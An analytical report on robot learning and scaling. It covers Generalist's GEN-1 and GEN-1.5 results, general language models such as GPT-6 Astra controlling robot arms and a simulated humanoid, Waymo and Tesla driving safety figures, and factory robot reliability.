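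In April 2026 Generalist released GEN-1, pretrained on more than 500,000 hours of recordings from people wearing low-cost devices. None of the pretraining data came from robots. Generalist then trained the model on about an hour of robot data for each task, from which it had to learn both the task and how to control the robot's body.

| Practised task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
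| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The robot also packed blocks 1,800 times in a row without help. A robot with a 99% chance of success on each independent attempt would have about one chance in 70 million of doing that, so GEN-1 must be much more reliable than 99% at packing blocks. Folding 86 T-shirts in a row is less conclusive, because a robot with a 99% success rate would manage that 42% of the time. Generalist says GEN-1 did not reach 99% on some other tasks.

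GEN-1's improvement over GEN-0 can't be attributed to more pretraining data alone, because GEN-1 also learned by RL, received human guidance and used new techniques for running the model. The improvement therefore fits the broad reading of scaling, but it doesn't show how much scaling would have contributed on the strict reading. It is also an improvement in reliability after practice on the task, which is little evidence of how the robot would perform in an unfamiliar home.

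### Learning from one demonstration

People can often open an unfamiliar kind of jar after watching someone else do it. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, reports an early version of this ability in robots. It is a form of *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its input, with no change to its weights.

GEN-1.5 has a 30-second memory that holds video, other sensor readings and the robot's position. To show the model a task, such as opening a zip, a person performs it once with a pair of handheld grippers. The recording lasts 3 to 12 seconds and contains video and the grippers' movements. Software inserts the recording into the model's memory and fills the rest with the robot's current view. The model then continues the sequence by producing 100 movements a second, which it adjusts as new images arrive.

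The model succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten short tasks, including opening jars and taking money out of a wallet. The jar or wallet may be in a different position from the one in the demonstration, so replaying the recorded movements would often fail. The model has to infer the goal of the demonstration and reach it from another starting point.

The average success rate rose further, to 83%, after ten steps of gradient descent on five minutes of recordings per task, or about 50 demonstrations. Earlier robot models typically needed tens of thousands of steps to learn a task. On one task, a single step using one minute of data gave a success rate of 66.5%. Ten steps changed the model's weights by less than 0.15%, and Generalist compares the process to reminding someone of something they nearly know.

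In some demonstrations, a person did the task with bare hands in front of the robot's cameras, and the robot then did it too. A demonstration recorded in a simulator also worked, although the pretraining data contained no simulation. The company combined two recordings, one of a person unzipping a pouch and one of a person taking money out of it. The robot did both in sequence and supplied the movements in between, which neither recording contained.

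### A banana for a brush

Generalist also tested how the model performs when the equipment changes. It trained GEN-1.5 on five minutes of people using a brush to sweep a block into a bowl, then gave the robot other tools. With a banana, the robot swept the block much as it would have with the brush. With a dustpan, it changed its approach, got the block onto the pan and tipped it into the bowl. In another test, a sheet of paper covered the bowl, and the robot removed the paper before putting the block in.

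These robots already had some training on the basic task, so the tests show that they can adapt to different tools and obstacles, not that they can learn from a single demonstration. Generalist searched descriptions of almost 1.9 million scenes in its pretraining data and found nothing close to the way the robot used the dustpan. A search by description could miss a few seconds of dustpan use in a longer recording of cleaning, but the banana result would be hard to explain by memorisation.

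The model improvised more often when it had fewer training steps on the task. This may conflict with GEN-1's results, since long practice on a task might make a robot more reliable but less flexible. Flexibility can also be unwelcome. Some models that had learned only to put one block in a bowl began sorting blocks by colour. Generalist had already warned in its account of GEN-1 that unexpected behaviour could be a liability as well as a strength.

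### Did scaling alone produce the ability?

Generalist did not train GEN-1.5 to learn from demonstrations. The pretraining data were random, continuous stretches of people's activity in homes, warehouses and factories, with no sudden jumps from a demonstration to a live scene. As pretraining went on, the number of training steps the model needed for a new task fell from hundreds to tens to one, so the company tried using none.

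The company isn't sure why this worked. It may have worked because physical work is repetitive. Someone who packs one box usually packs another, so a model trained to predict what comes next must often continue a task it has just been shown. Language models may have learned to use examples in a similar way. Li (2026) reports in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* that Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia, also stresses recordings in which people make a mistake and correct it.

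All this supports Gwern's argument that varied prediction tasks can produce abilities nobody designed. But GEN-1.5 is not a clean test of the strict reading, because Generalist made "surgical" changes to the architecture and the training algorithm during more than eight months of pretraining, and credits them with sudden improvements. It says none of the architectural changes was meant to encourage in-context learning, but a change can have effects its designers did not intend, as the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM shows.

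If the changes were routine engineering, GEN-1.5 supports the middle reading. If one of them was in effect a new architecture, and the ability would not have appeared without it, the middle reading is wrong in this case and only the broad one still holds. To find out, Generalist could train the final design on different amounts of data and measure how often each resulting model succeeds after one demonstration. Instead, it has published the model's next-action error over the three phases of training, during which both the amount of training and the design changed.

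It is also unclear how new the ten tasks were. Generalist says it did not deliberately add them to the pretraining data and chose its demonstrations without regard to what those data contained. But hundreds of thousands of hours of ordinary work could easily include many zips and jars. Li reports that Fan is cautiously optimistic but thinks success from one demonstration depends on how much a task differs from the pretraining data. The small change in the model's weights fits that view, since an unfamiliar skill would presumably require a larger change.

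Ted Xiao, who worked on robotics at Google DeepMind, thinks GEN-1.5 is the best result so far on learning from one demonstration, and says the jump in ability reminded him of using GPT-3 for the first time. But all the success rates come from Generalist, which has not published enough for outsiders to reproduce the model. If the company gave an outside group access to a robot, the group could still test the claim by choosing its own tasks and measuring how quickly the success rate falls as the tasks become less like those in the pretraining data.

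## General-purpose language models in control of robots

The robots in Figure's and Generalist's trials ran networks trained on recordings of physical work. Since September 2026, several groups have instead connected robots to GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that OpenAI sells mainly for programming, research and office work. The model was surprisingly good at working out what to do in unfamiliar scenes, but much worse at executing the actions precisely.

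### From choosing steps to naming positions

Google's SayCan (2022) used a language model only to choose the robot's next step. When asked to clean up a spill, it would list steps such as finding a rag and going to the spill (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). SayCan ranked each of the robot's existing skills by multiplying its estimated usefulness for the request by the robot's estimated chance of succeeding at it in the current situation. Separate software then carried out the highest-ranked skill, so the language model could not add new movements.

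In 2023, Google researchers took a model that handled images and text and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The result, RT-2, was the first vision-language-action model (VLA). It output the gripper's position and rotation as a string of numbers. The largest version had 55 billion parameters, ran on four chips outside the robot, and could issue only one to three commands a second.

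At the time, robotics companies mostly built on much smaller models. The blogger ameliakmichael noted before Astra's release that π0 started from a model with 3 billion parameters and Figure's Helix from one with 7 billion. These smaller models were already good enough at recognising objects and parsing instructions, so better language models made little difference to robots. The blogger suggested in the same post that a capable enough general model might one day control robots directly, in which case scaling laws measured on robot data would underestimate future progress.

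In July 2026, there was little sign that general-purpose language models could control robots well. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, gave several general models direct control of a simulated arm in kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove. Success rates ranged from 0% to 5.5%. The models did better when they supervised a vision-language-action model (VLA), but on average the VLA did even better without supervision.

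Astra came out eight weeks later. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) describes how it controls a two-armed robot. At each turn Astra receives three camera images, one from the head and one from each wrist, along with the current position of both grippers. It replies with a target for one gripper or both. A full target has seven numbers per arm: three for position, three for angle and one for how far the gripper is open. Ordinary software calculates which joint angles would put the gripper there (*inverse kinematics*), rejects targets the arm can't reach, and moves the arm. Astra then gets new images and a report of how far the gripper ended up from the target.

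No other trained network sits between Astra and the motors, and Astra's weights do not change during the task. In this setup it also gets no depth measurements, so it has to judge distances from the images.

### A block in a bowl and a piece in a puzzle

Robocurve, which published one of the first tests, connected Astra to a pair of real robot arms. According to Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, compared with 8 of 20 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Astra fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20 attempts. It often gripped the piece by its knob and carried it to the right place, but then couldn't line it up.

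Zhang and colleagues found the same contrast on a much larger scale. They tested Astra on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, with 50 attempts at each. Astra succeeded in 472 of 2,100 attempts (22.5%), which put it above all 40 specialised models on the public leaderboard, the best of which was DM0.5.

| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% | 0% |
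| Open | 31.0% | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 1.7% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% | 0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 0% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% | 0.9% |

The "Open" tasks are the most relevant to a stranger's kitchen. *RoboDojo* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, describes them as new tasks that require skills found elsewhere in the training data. The specialised models had been trained on those skills, yet none of the nine highest-ranked ones succeeded at more than 4.3% of these tasks. In one task that involved solving an equation, Astra succeeded 40% of the time and no specialised model ever did.

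The results reversed when the difficulty was physical. The best specialised model built a tower in 79% of attempts and Astra in 2%. In one failure, Astra knocked over the tower while reaching for the next block. In a mahjong task, Astra could pick out the tile that matched its opponent's but never finished the task. The best specialised model finished it 90% of the time.

Astra also had help that the specialised models lacked, because its instructions described each task and how the benchmark scores partial progress. Zhang and colleagues couldn't rule out that material about the benchmark was in Astra's training data. By 1 October three newer entries had overtaken it at the top of the leaderboard, according to Sina's *看一遍就会，三星&上交提出RoboICL新方法，GPT-6 Astra多项机器人操控评测全面领先* (2026).

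The researchers also tested Astra under changed conditions in eight scenes where it could already pick up the right object. It succeeded in all eight with the camera images upside down, in six with the images mirrored, and in four with the coordinate axes reversed. In one of the reversed-axes runs, Astra noted that it had confused forward and back, and corrected its next moves. These results are impressive compared with those of the VLAs in LIBERO-Plus, some of which mostly failed after a change of viewpoint, but Astra had only eight attempts per change, and nobody ran the specialised models under the same conditions.

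Results on real robots have been worse. Zhang and colleagues stopped their tests after Astra repeatedly made unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment. Of the 33 attempts they kept, one fully succeeded. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026), real robots given no examples of the tasks succeeded 40% of the time overall. They were reliable at picking things up and putting them down, but failed completely at some tasks that left little room for error.

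### Working with a robot model

Whether Astra looks better or worse than a specialised model depends heavily on the test. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, the robotics company Galbot (2026) compared Astra with π0.5 on ten simulated tasks, mostly picking up objects with one arm. π0.5 had broad robot training but none on these tasks. Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts and π0.5 in 18. Ten other tasks required controlling the fingers of two robot hands, and π0.5 was trained on 100 demonstrations of each. On these tasks, π0.5 scored 44 out of 100 for progress and Astra scored 17.

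The two models often did best together. For the finger tasks, π0.5 proposed each movement and Astra either accepted it or substituted its own. Astra replaced only 12% of the movements, yet the score rose to 62. The combination also succeeded in 24 of 50 attempts on selected RoboDojo tasks, compared with 13 for Astra alone. This is a change from July, when supervision by a general model usually made a VLA worse. However, Galbot chose many of the RoboDojo tasks because π0.5 was bad at them. On the ten easy pick-up tasks, the combination did slightly worse than Astra alone.

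This division of labour resembles SayCan's, except that the general model can now take control of the arm when the specialised one gets stuck. The arrangement counts as scaling under the broad reading, and probably as routine engineering under the middle one.

### A simulated humanoid

Later versions of Astra have controlled robots that are harder to operate. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) followed an October trial in which the company had language models control physical robot arms in its lab. The November test used a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, a camera in its head and three-fingered hands. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts at each task, all in scenes with a new room, lighting and layout.

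GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. The models were scored on familiar tasks in new scenes, so this is decent evidence that what they learned during practice carried over to unfamiliar rooms, at least in simulation.

Astra's success rate varied sharply by task. It succeeded in every attempt at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor. Every model also walked to its goal in every attempt. If those walks counted as successes, these four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes, and it succeeded in only 21 of 60 attempts at the other six.

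Two of those six were ordinary housework. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts. No model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. A dish has to go between the prongs of a rack, and a shirt changes shape as the robot lifts it, whereas piano keys and abacus beads stay where they are. A humanoid can load a real dishwasher, as Figure's Helix 02, which had trained on robot data, was already doing in January. The general models had not learned how to do it in five attempts.

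### Did robot data teach Astra to do this?

If Astra learned to control robots from text, images and computer tasks alone, then general training can produce physical skill, and the shortage of robot data matters less than most roboticists believed. If OpenAI trained it on robot recordings, the result is better evidence of the value of those recordings than of what general training can do.

Sources disagree about whether Astra was trained on robot data. Vedder writes that it was the first publicly released model of its kind pretrained on both first-person human video and teleoperation data, and cites only Robocurve's report of its tests for this. The Huxiu article describes Astra as a general model with no special training for robots. OpenAI presented Astra as an advance in computer use, science and professional work, and does not appear to have said publicly whether its training included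 robot data.

Circumstantial evidence supports Vedder's version. Astra's success rate on RoboDojo was about 25 times GPT-5.5's, a very large jump between two general models from the same company. OpenAI also had robotics staff, and in March it leased 200,000 square feet in the San Francisco Bay Area for robotics, according to Huxiu's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026). It therefore had the means to collect such data.

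But Williams points out that Astra got better at the same time at building 3D computer models, including one of a car's transmission. ARC Prize found a similar jump in how quickly Astra learned unfamiliar games. A broad improvement in spatial reasoning could explain all these gains, even without training on robot recordings. Anthropic's models can control robots too. Berman and colleagues described the ones they tested in July as having "no robotics training", and within a few months newer ones were putting blocks into bowls and finishing second in the humanoid test. Anthropic may have added robot data in between, but it seems more likely that general training accounts for at least part of the ability.

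Astra's good judgment and poor precision are what one would expect from a model trained on a great deal of text and no physical interaction. But one would also expect them from a model trained on video of people, since Physical Intelligence's robots mostly learned from such video what to do rather than how to move. OpenAI could settle the question by disclosing the training data, or better, by training a smaller version with and without robot recordings and comparing the two.

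Under the strict reading, Astra counts as a success for scaling only if its training included no new kind of data and its robot skills came from more pretraining. Astra was also trained with reinforcement learning (RL), and if RL produced those skills, Astra does not count under this reading, even if no robot data was used. The middle reading allows first-person video and teleoperation data, so Astra can still count if Vedder's account is right, but not if the skills came from RL. Under the broad reading, Astra is evidence for scaling whichever account is right.

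Whether Astra had any robot data matters for forecasts, because estimates such as Goldberg's 100,000 years assume that robots have to learn physical work mostly from such data. If Astra had none, a model can already learn to handle objects in simple ways from other sources, and robot data may be needed mainly for the last few millimetres of a movement.

### Seconds of thinking for each movement

Astra is far too slow for most physical work. According to the later Huxiu article, it takes 18.56 seconds to make a single decision and took four hours to put some pens in a holder. The delay matters little when the scene stays still, but it rules out tasks like catching a slipping glass. Many simulated tests avoid the problem by pausing the simulation while the model chooses its next action.

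A general-purpose language model can be far too slow to control a walking robot in real time. Galbot had Astra direct a simulated robot for 30 seconds, which took 250 decisions at an average of 39.86 seconds each, or nearly three hours of computation. Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling the joints of a four-legged robot takes about 83 commands a second. That is more than 3,000 times the rate at which Astra made decisions in Galbot's test.

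More scale would increase the delay in the short run, because larger models and longer reasoning both take more time. Faster chips help, and so do smaller models that match older large ones, but a speedup of thousands of times is a lot to expect from these alone. A robot also can't depend on a distant data centre if the connection may drop. The obvious remedy is to have a small onboard network handle fast reactions, as Figure does with a controller that runs 200 times a second.

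Another remedy is for the model to write a program that controls the robot. Zhang and colleagues asked Astra to write one for two simulated hands at a piano, which had to issue commands every 0.05 seconds. After 33 attempts at "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", Astra's program scored 0.90 on a measure that penalises wrong and missing notes, where 1 is perfect. A network trained by RL scored 0.89. The program played an unfamiliar C major scale just as well, but scored only 0.56 on D major, which includes black keys. On a Chopin excerpt, Astra reached 0.60 after 150 attempts.

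Programs of this kind can also fail when the scene changes. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared two ways of using Astra with a real two-armed robot, which had to pick a named object out of three and put it in the correct one of two containers. When Astra wrote conventional software to find the objects and plan the movements, the robot succeeded in 30% of 20 scenes. When Astra looked at the images and chose the movements itself, the robot succeeded in 90%. The software failed on awkward shapes such as clamps, because somebody has to anticipate every case. The test was small and came from Toloka, a company that sells training data, but it favours Sutton's argument against hand-built methods and suggests that the argument applies even when an AI builds them.

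### Cost

Each attempt in Toropov's test cost about $5, and the four hours with the pens cost $55. On Galbot's RoboDojo tasks, Astra used 1.13 billion tokens for 50 attempts, or about 23 million per attempt. These costs are more than a household would pay to have a table cleared.

Lowering the cost seems to require time and engineering much more than new ideas. Much of the model's input at each turn repeats earlier input, which the developer can store instead of processing again. In the RoboICL project, which Sina describes, 92% of the input came from such a store. A small add-on that decided when to continue a movement already planned cut calls to Astra by a third on one task and by nearly half on another. The success rate fell slightly on the first task and rose slightly on the second, with only five attempts at each.

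### Precision, contact and force

It is harder to tell whether more scale will fix the lack of precision. From GPT-5.5 to Astra, the success rate rose from 3% to 31% on RoboDojo's Open tasks, but only from 0% to 4% on the precision tasks. If this pattern continued, robots would understand what people want long before they could do precise tasks such as plugging in a charger. However, two models are too few to establish a trend, and OpenAI has not said how much larger Astra is.

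Some of the weakness may come from how researchers connect the model to the robot. A person who had to control a robot arm by typing coordinates, with only photographs to go by, would probably also struggle to fit a puzzle piece. A target position can't express "press gently until it clicks". Zhou and colleagues found that Astra could use depth measurements and signals from touch sensors, including using touch to correct its movements. But on a new set of simulated tasks that required both turning and moving an object into exact alignment, it succeeded only 11.1% of the time.

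Better use of examples can also help, although the evidence conflicts. RoboICL gave Astra one recorded demonstration of most tasks and a record of its own earlier actions and their results. On a task that required dropping a coin through a slot, Astra averaged 16 out of 100 in Zhang's tests and 78 with RoboICL, with full marks in 37 of 50 attempts. Yet when Zhang and colleagues gave Astra a single demonstration, its success rate across 34 tasks fell from 22.9% to 17.9%, and to 12.9% when the demonstration was in words. *VICTR* (2026) tested Astra with ten demonstrations per task and found that they helped it less than they helped π0.5.

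The difference may lie in what the model has in memory besides the demonstration. RoboICL had room for 24 pieces of experience at a time. Its average score on four tasks was 61 when 22 pieces came from the demonstration and two from the robot's own attempt, and 80 when 12 came from each. Zhang and colleagues showed Astra the images from only its last two turns, so it may have copied positions from a demonstration in which the objects were in different places, and may have had too little memory of its own mistakes to correct them. *VICTR* likewise suggests that Astra might learn more from its own attempts. Astra seems to need the information in a form it can reason about, whereas Generalist's GEN-1.5 picks up a task from seconds of recorded movement.

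These gains came without a larger model or a new learning principle, so they support the middle reading. The problem remains on real hardware, where RoboICL's robot, given three demonstrations, got a peg into its hole in two of five attempts. Brooks's objection that video leaves out touch also still applies.

OpenAI is betting that general models can control robots. In November 2026 it broke up its robotics team and moved the researchers to other groups (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*). *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* (O'Shei, 2026) cites an Nvidia study in which a system running Astra succeeded 74.8% of the time on a simulated benchmark, compared with 51.0% for specialised models. In the same article, Russ Tedrake objects that robotics companies working on factory floors gather physical data about each site that general datasets can't reproduce. If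 robots do need such data, companies can collect it, which the middle reading would allow. But a robot that needs data from every new site would not meet the standard of working in an ordinary kitchen it has never seen.

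## Self-driving cars and factory robots at work

Companies have tested learned control for longer and on a far larger scale on public roads than in homes. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by June 2026, according to its safety data. A car's job is easier than a household robot's in one way, because it has to avoid objects but doesn't have to handle them. However, it moves among people who may act unpredictably, and its mistakes can be fatal.

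### Does a bigger model drive better?

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained 84 transformers on a collection of 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers. The networks were small, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters. Each received a simplified description of the past five seconds rather than camera images. The description represented the road as lines and included the state of the traffic lights and the position, speed and size of other road users. From this, each network predicted where eight road users would go over the next 11 seconds.

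The prediction error followed

L(C) = aC^b + L∞,

where C is the training compute, b is negative, and L∞ is the error that more compute would not remove. A curve without L∞ fitted clearly worse. Some of that remaining error may be real unpredictability, but the researchers also suspect the limited dataset and the simplified description of the scene. If the description leaves out which way a pedestrian is looking, more driving recorded in the same form won't put it back.

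The fitted exponents imply that with ten times more compute, the model should be about 4.3 times as large and train on 2.8 times as many examples. For language, the Chinchilla study recommended increasing both by a factor of 3.2. Even so, the best driving model for a given amount of compute was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. One possible reason is that most driving is uneventful, so the training set must be large to include enough of the rarer situations. Small models also respond quickly, which matters in a car.

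The researchers then tested whether lower error meant better driving. They briefly trained each network to follow a route, then had it drive in a simulator for 30 seconds at a time. A run failed if the car hit something or covered a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. Failures fell as pretraining compute rose, following the same form of curve as error.

Several earlier studies found that better prediction did not lead to better driving, but they compared networks of different designs, while Baniodeh and colleagues changed only the scale. Prediction error may therefore be a reasonable guide when a developer enlarges one design, but a poor one for choosing between designs, or between datasets, as Generalist AI found with robots.

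This is good evidence for the strict reading in one part of the driving problem. The compute budgets covered a little more than a hundredfold range, which the researchers consider too narrow to establish a law for driving failures. They also reported no test in a city outside the training data, so the study provides little evidence about unfamiliar surroundings.

In a side experiment relevant to the shortage of robot data, the group trained networks only on the movements of other road users, then had them predict the Waymo car's own path. Ten miles of observing others was as useful for training as two to three miles of demonstrations. This is encouraging for training robots on video of people, but Waymo's cars recorded all the data with their own sensors, and other cars resemble a Waymo much more than human hands resemble robot grippers.

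### What surrounds the network

A Waymo car uses cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Waymo maps an area in detail before offering rides there. In December 2025, Waymo described a separate software layer on the car that checks a planned path before the car follows it. In ambiguous situations, the car can contact remote staff for guidance.

Tesla's approach is closer to what most people would call scaling alone. Its cars rely on cameras, and one network turns the images into steering, braking and acceleration (*end-to-end* control). Tesla's customers own millions of cars that can supply video, and the company doesn't use lidar or detailed maps like Waymo's. If this works everywhere, it will strongly support the middle reading. Waymo's success supports that reading less clearly, because the network isn't enough by itself if a car also needs hand-written checks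 and people on call.

However, Tesla also limits where its driverless cars operate. Kothari reported on 2 December 2026, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, that the service was expanding to two northern suburbs of Austin, and that the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel, would start in Miami on 10 December, after Austin and Dallas. Regulation and the need for depots could explain the gradual expansion even if the cars could already drive anywhere.

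### Miles and injuries

Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Crashes with an injury, through June 2026 | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
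| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

The smallest improvement is in rear-end crashes, which include those where another driver hit the Waymo. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, or about 3 when 58 were expected. With so few crashes, chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere between about 85% and 99%.

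These are the company's own comparisons, and the human benchmark depends on adjustments, such as one for injury crashes not reported to the police. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller but still large difference. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

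Tesla has published much less. In July 2026 its head of AI said the cars had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Human drivers in Waymo's cities have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so an average driver would have a 92% chance of covering 380,000 miles without one. Tesla would need about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show with 95% confidence that its cars have a lower rate.

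Dow (2026) reported in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* that the fleet's unsupervised total reached 1 million miles in early September. Three months later Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari notes that the company didn't say whether these include miles with a supervisor. If they are all unsupervised, the fleet averaged about seven times as many miles per day after September as it did over the summer.

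Most Teslas that drive themselves have a human driver who must be ready to take over, so their crash rates measure the person and the software together. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, from the newsletter Motorhead (2026), argues that crashes have recently grown faster than miles driven for both the supervised cars and the robotaxis. It also reports that city streets rose from 36% to 42% of supervised miles in about a year. City driving is harder, so this shift, rather than worse software, could explain some of the increase. Motorhead is a persistent critic of Tesla, Tesla has its own interest in the results, and we can't tell from either side's figures whether cameras and one network are enough.

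### New cities

A new city is an unfamiliar environment for a driverless car. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Waymo served 14 cities in September 2026. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone that month, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

This expansion has not obviously made the cars less safe. An earlier peer-reviewed paper, which Waymo summarises, covered 56.7 million miles and found 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 82% fewer with cyclists and 96% fewer at intersections. After nearly five times as many miles, the figures were 93%, 86% and 96%. Because the later totals include the earlier miles, any change would show up slowly in them, but a serious decline in safety would probably have been visible by now.

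Waymo's expansion doesn't show that scaling produces cars that can drive in any city. As its data grew, Waymo also changed its software, sensors, maps and staffing, and it chose the next cities itself. The cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, a limitation analysts have raised, according to Quartz (2026). They therefore don't yet work in ordinary places without data collected there beforehand. To isolate the effect of scale, Waymo could train one design on different amounts of data, test each version in an unmapped city with a safety driver, and count how often the driver has to take over.

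Operating limits also affect the safety figures. When heavy rain flooded Bay Area streets on 18 November 2026, Waymo reduced its fleet and then stopped the service at about 11 a.m., by which time at least two cars had got into trouble, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Pausing was sensible, but it leaves some of the most difficult miles out of Waymo's record, while the human benchmark includes people who drove through storms.

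The benchmark excludes freeways, where Waymo had one of its worst problems of the year. In June 2026 it recalled nearly 4,000 cars after some drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The cars were due back on Bay Area freeways by August, with software updated to handle closures better (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*). The data in Waymo's scaling study included freeways, road closures and construction zones. If the cars' networks trained on similar data, that data covered all three, but perhaps too rarely in combination.

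The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars that keep running into situations they aren't prepared for. The number of glitches can rise even if the cars aren't getting worse, because a fleet that drives ten times as far will encounter a once-in-ten-million-miles event ten times as often. Large deployments are useful partly because they expose rare failures that a trial with a few hundred attempts, like Figure's in 30 homes, would almost certainly miss.

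### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But sometimes a car first asked a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced this check as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller. During the blackout, the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and cars waited in the road.

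The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, reports 1,593 stoppages among just over 800 cars, and says Waymo had about 70 remote assistants. Such a system can fail suddenly. For example, if each of 800 cars asked for help once an hour and each answer took 30 seconds, seven assistants could keep up. If each car asked every five minutes, it would take 80. The cars' problems are normally unrelated, so a small staff is enough, but a blackout gives all the cars the same problem at once.

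During the outage, one city employee waited 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline for emergency services. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, and one Waymo delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, which is a danger for any car that relies on remote help. Some robotaxis blocked others. An analysis from Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, suggests that freeing them in the right order is difficult if the software treats every car as independent.

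Having hundreds of dark intersections at once, for hours, was new, though no single one was very unfamiliar. A network that had learned to cross a dark intersection perfectly could still have gotten stuck, because the delay came from a rule about when to ask for help. More driving data might have led Waymo to drop the rule sooner, but the data itself wouldn't have removed it.

Waymo fixed the problem mainly through design. Its product director told a city hearing that the company can now notify the whole fleet of a regional outage, so cars at dark traffic lights don't need to contact an assistant (Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The middle reading allows routine engineering like this, and the case doesn't require a new learning principle.

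Sutton could still object that people had to notice the fault and update the software, whereas an intelligent driver would have adapted that evening. Human drivers did get through the dark intersections, though much of the city was in gridlock. The case also weakens the common assumption that a confused machine can always stop safely. A household robot that freezes while holding a pan of hot oil would pose a similar problem.

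### Factories

Factory owners can remove much of the variety that makes roads and homes difficult. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced *Gemini Robotics 2.5* and reported that a humanoid running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. Figure said in 2025 that its previous robot had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina. AgiBot has reported 99.99% success on electronics lines.

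These percentages refer to different jobs, but if a robot handles one part a minute, a 96% success rate means a failure about every 25 minutes. At 99.99%, the robot fails about once a week, even if it runs day and night. To show with 95% confidence that a robot is at least that reliable, a company would need about 30,000 attempts in a row without a failure. At one attempt a minute, that takes about three weeks, so a factory can verify reliability that would be very expensive to measure in homes.

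High reliability at one site reveals little about how a robot would do elsewhere. Suppose it succeeds with probability s in situations like those in its training and with probability g in unfamiliar ones, and that a share u of the situations it meets are unfamiliar. Its overall success rate is

(1 − u)s + ug.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 99.9% of familiar situations (s) and 50% of unfamiliar ones (g). In a factory where one situation in 1,000 is unfamiliar, it succeeds 99.85% of the time. In homes where one in five is unfamiliar, it succeeds about 90% of the time. Factory engineers can make the share of unfamiliar situations (u) tiny by keeping the lighting, the position of the parts and the order of the steps constant. If only one situation in 10,000 were unfamiliar, a robot that always succeeded in familiar situations would succeed 99.99% of the time, even if it failed in every unfamiliar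 one.

Practice also helps robots more in factories than in homes. When a factory robot keeps dropping the same connector, engineers can record corrections for that movement, train the robot on it with RL, or move the tray. The next thousand connectors will be almost identical, so the improvement lasts. In homes, a correction for one family's drawer may not help much with the next family's.

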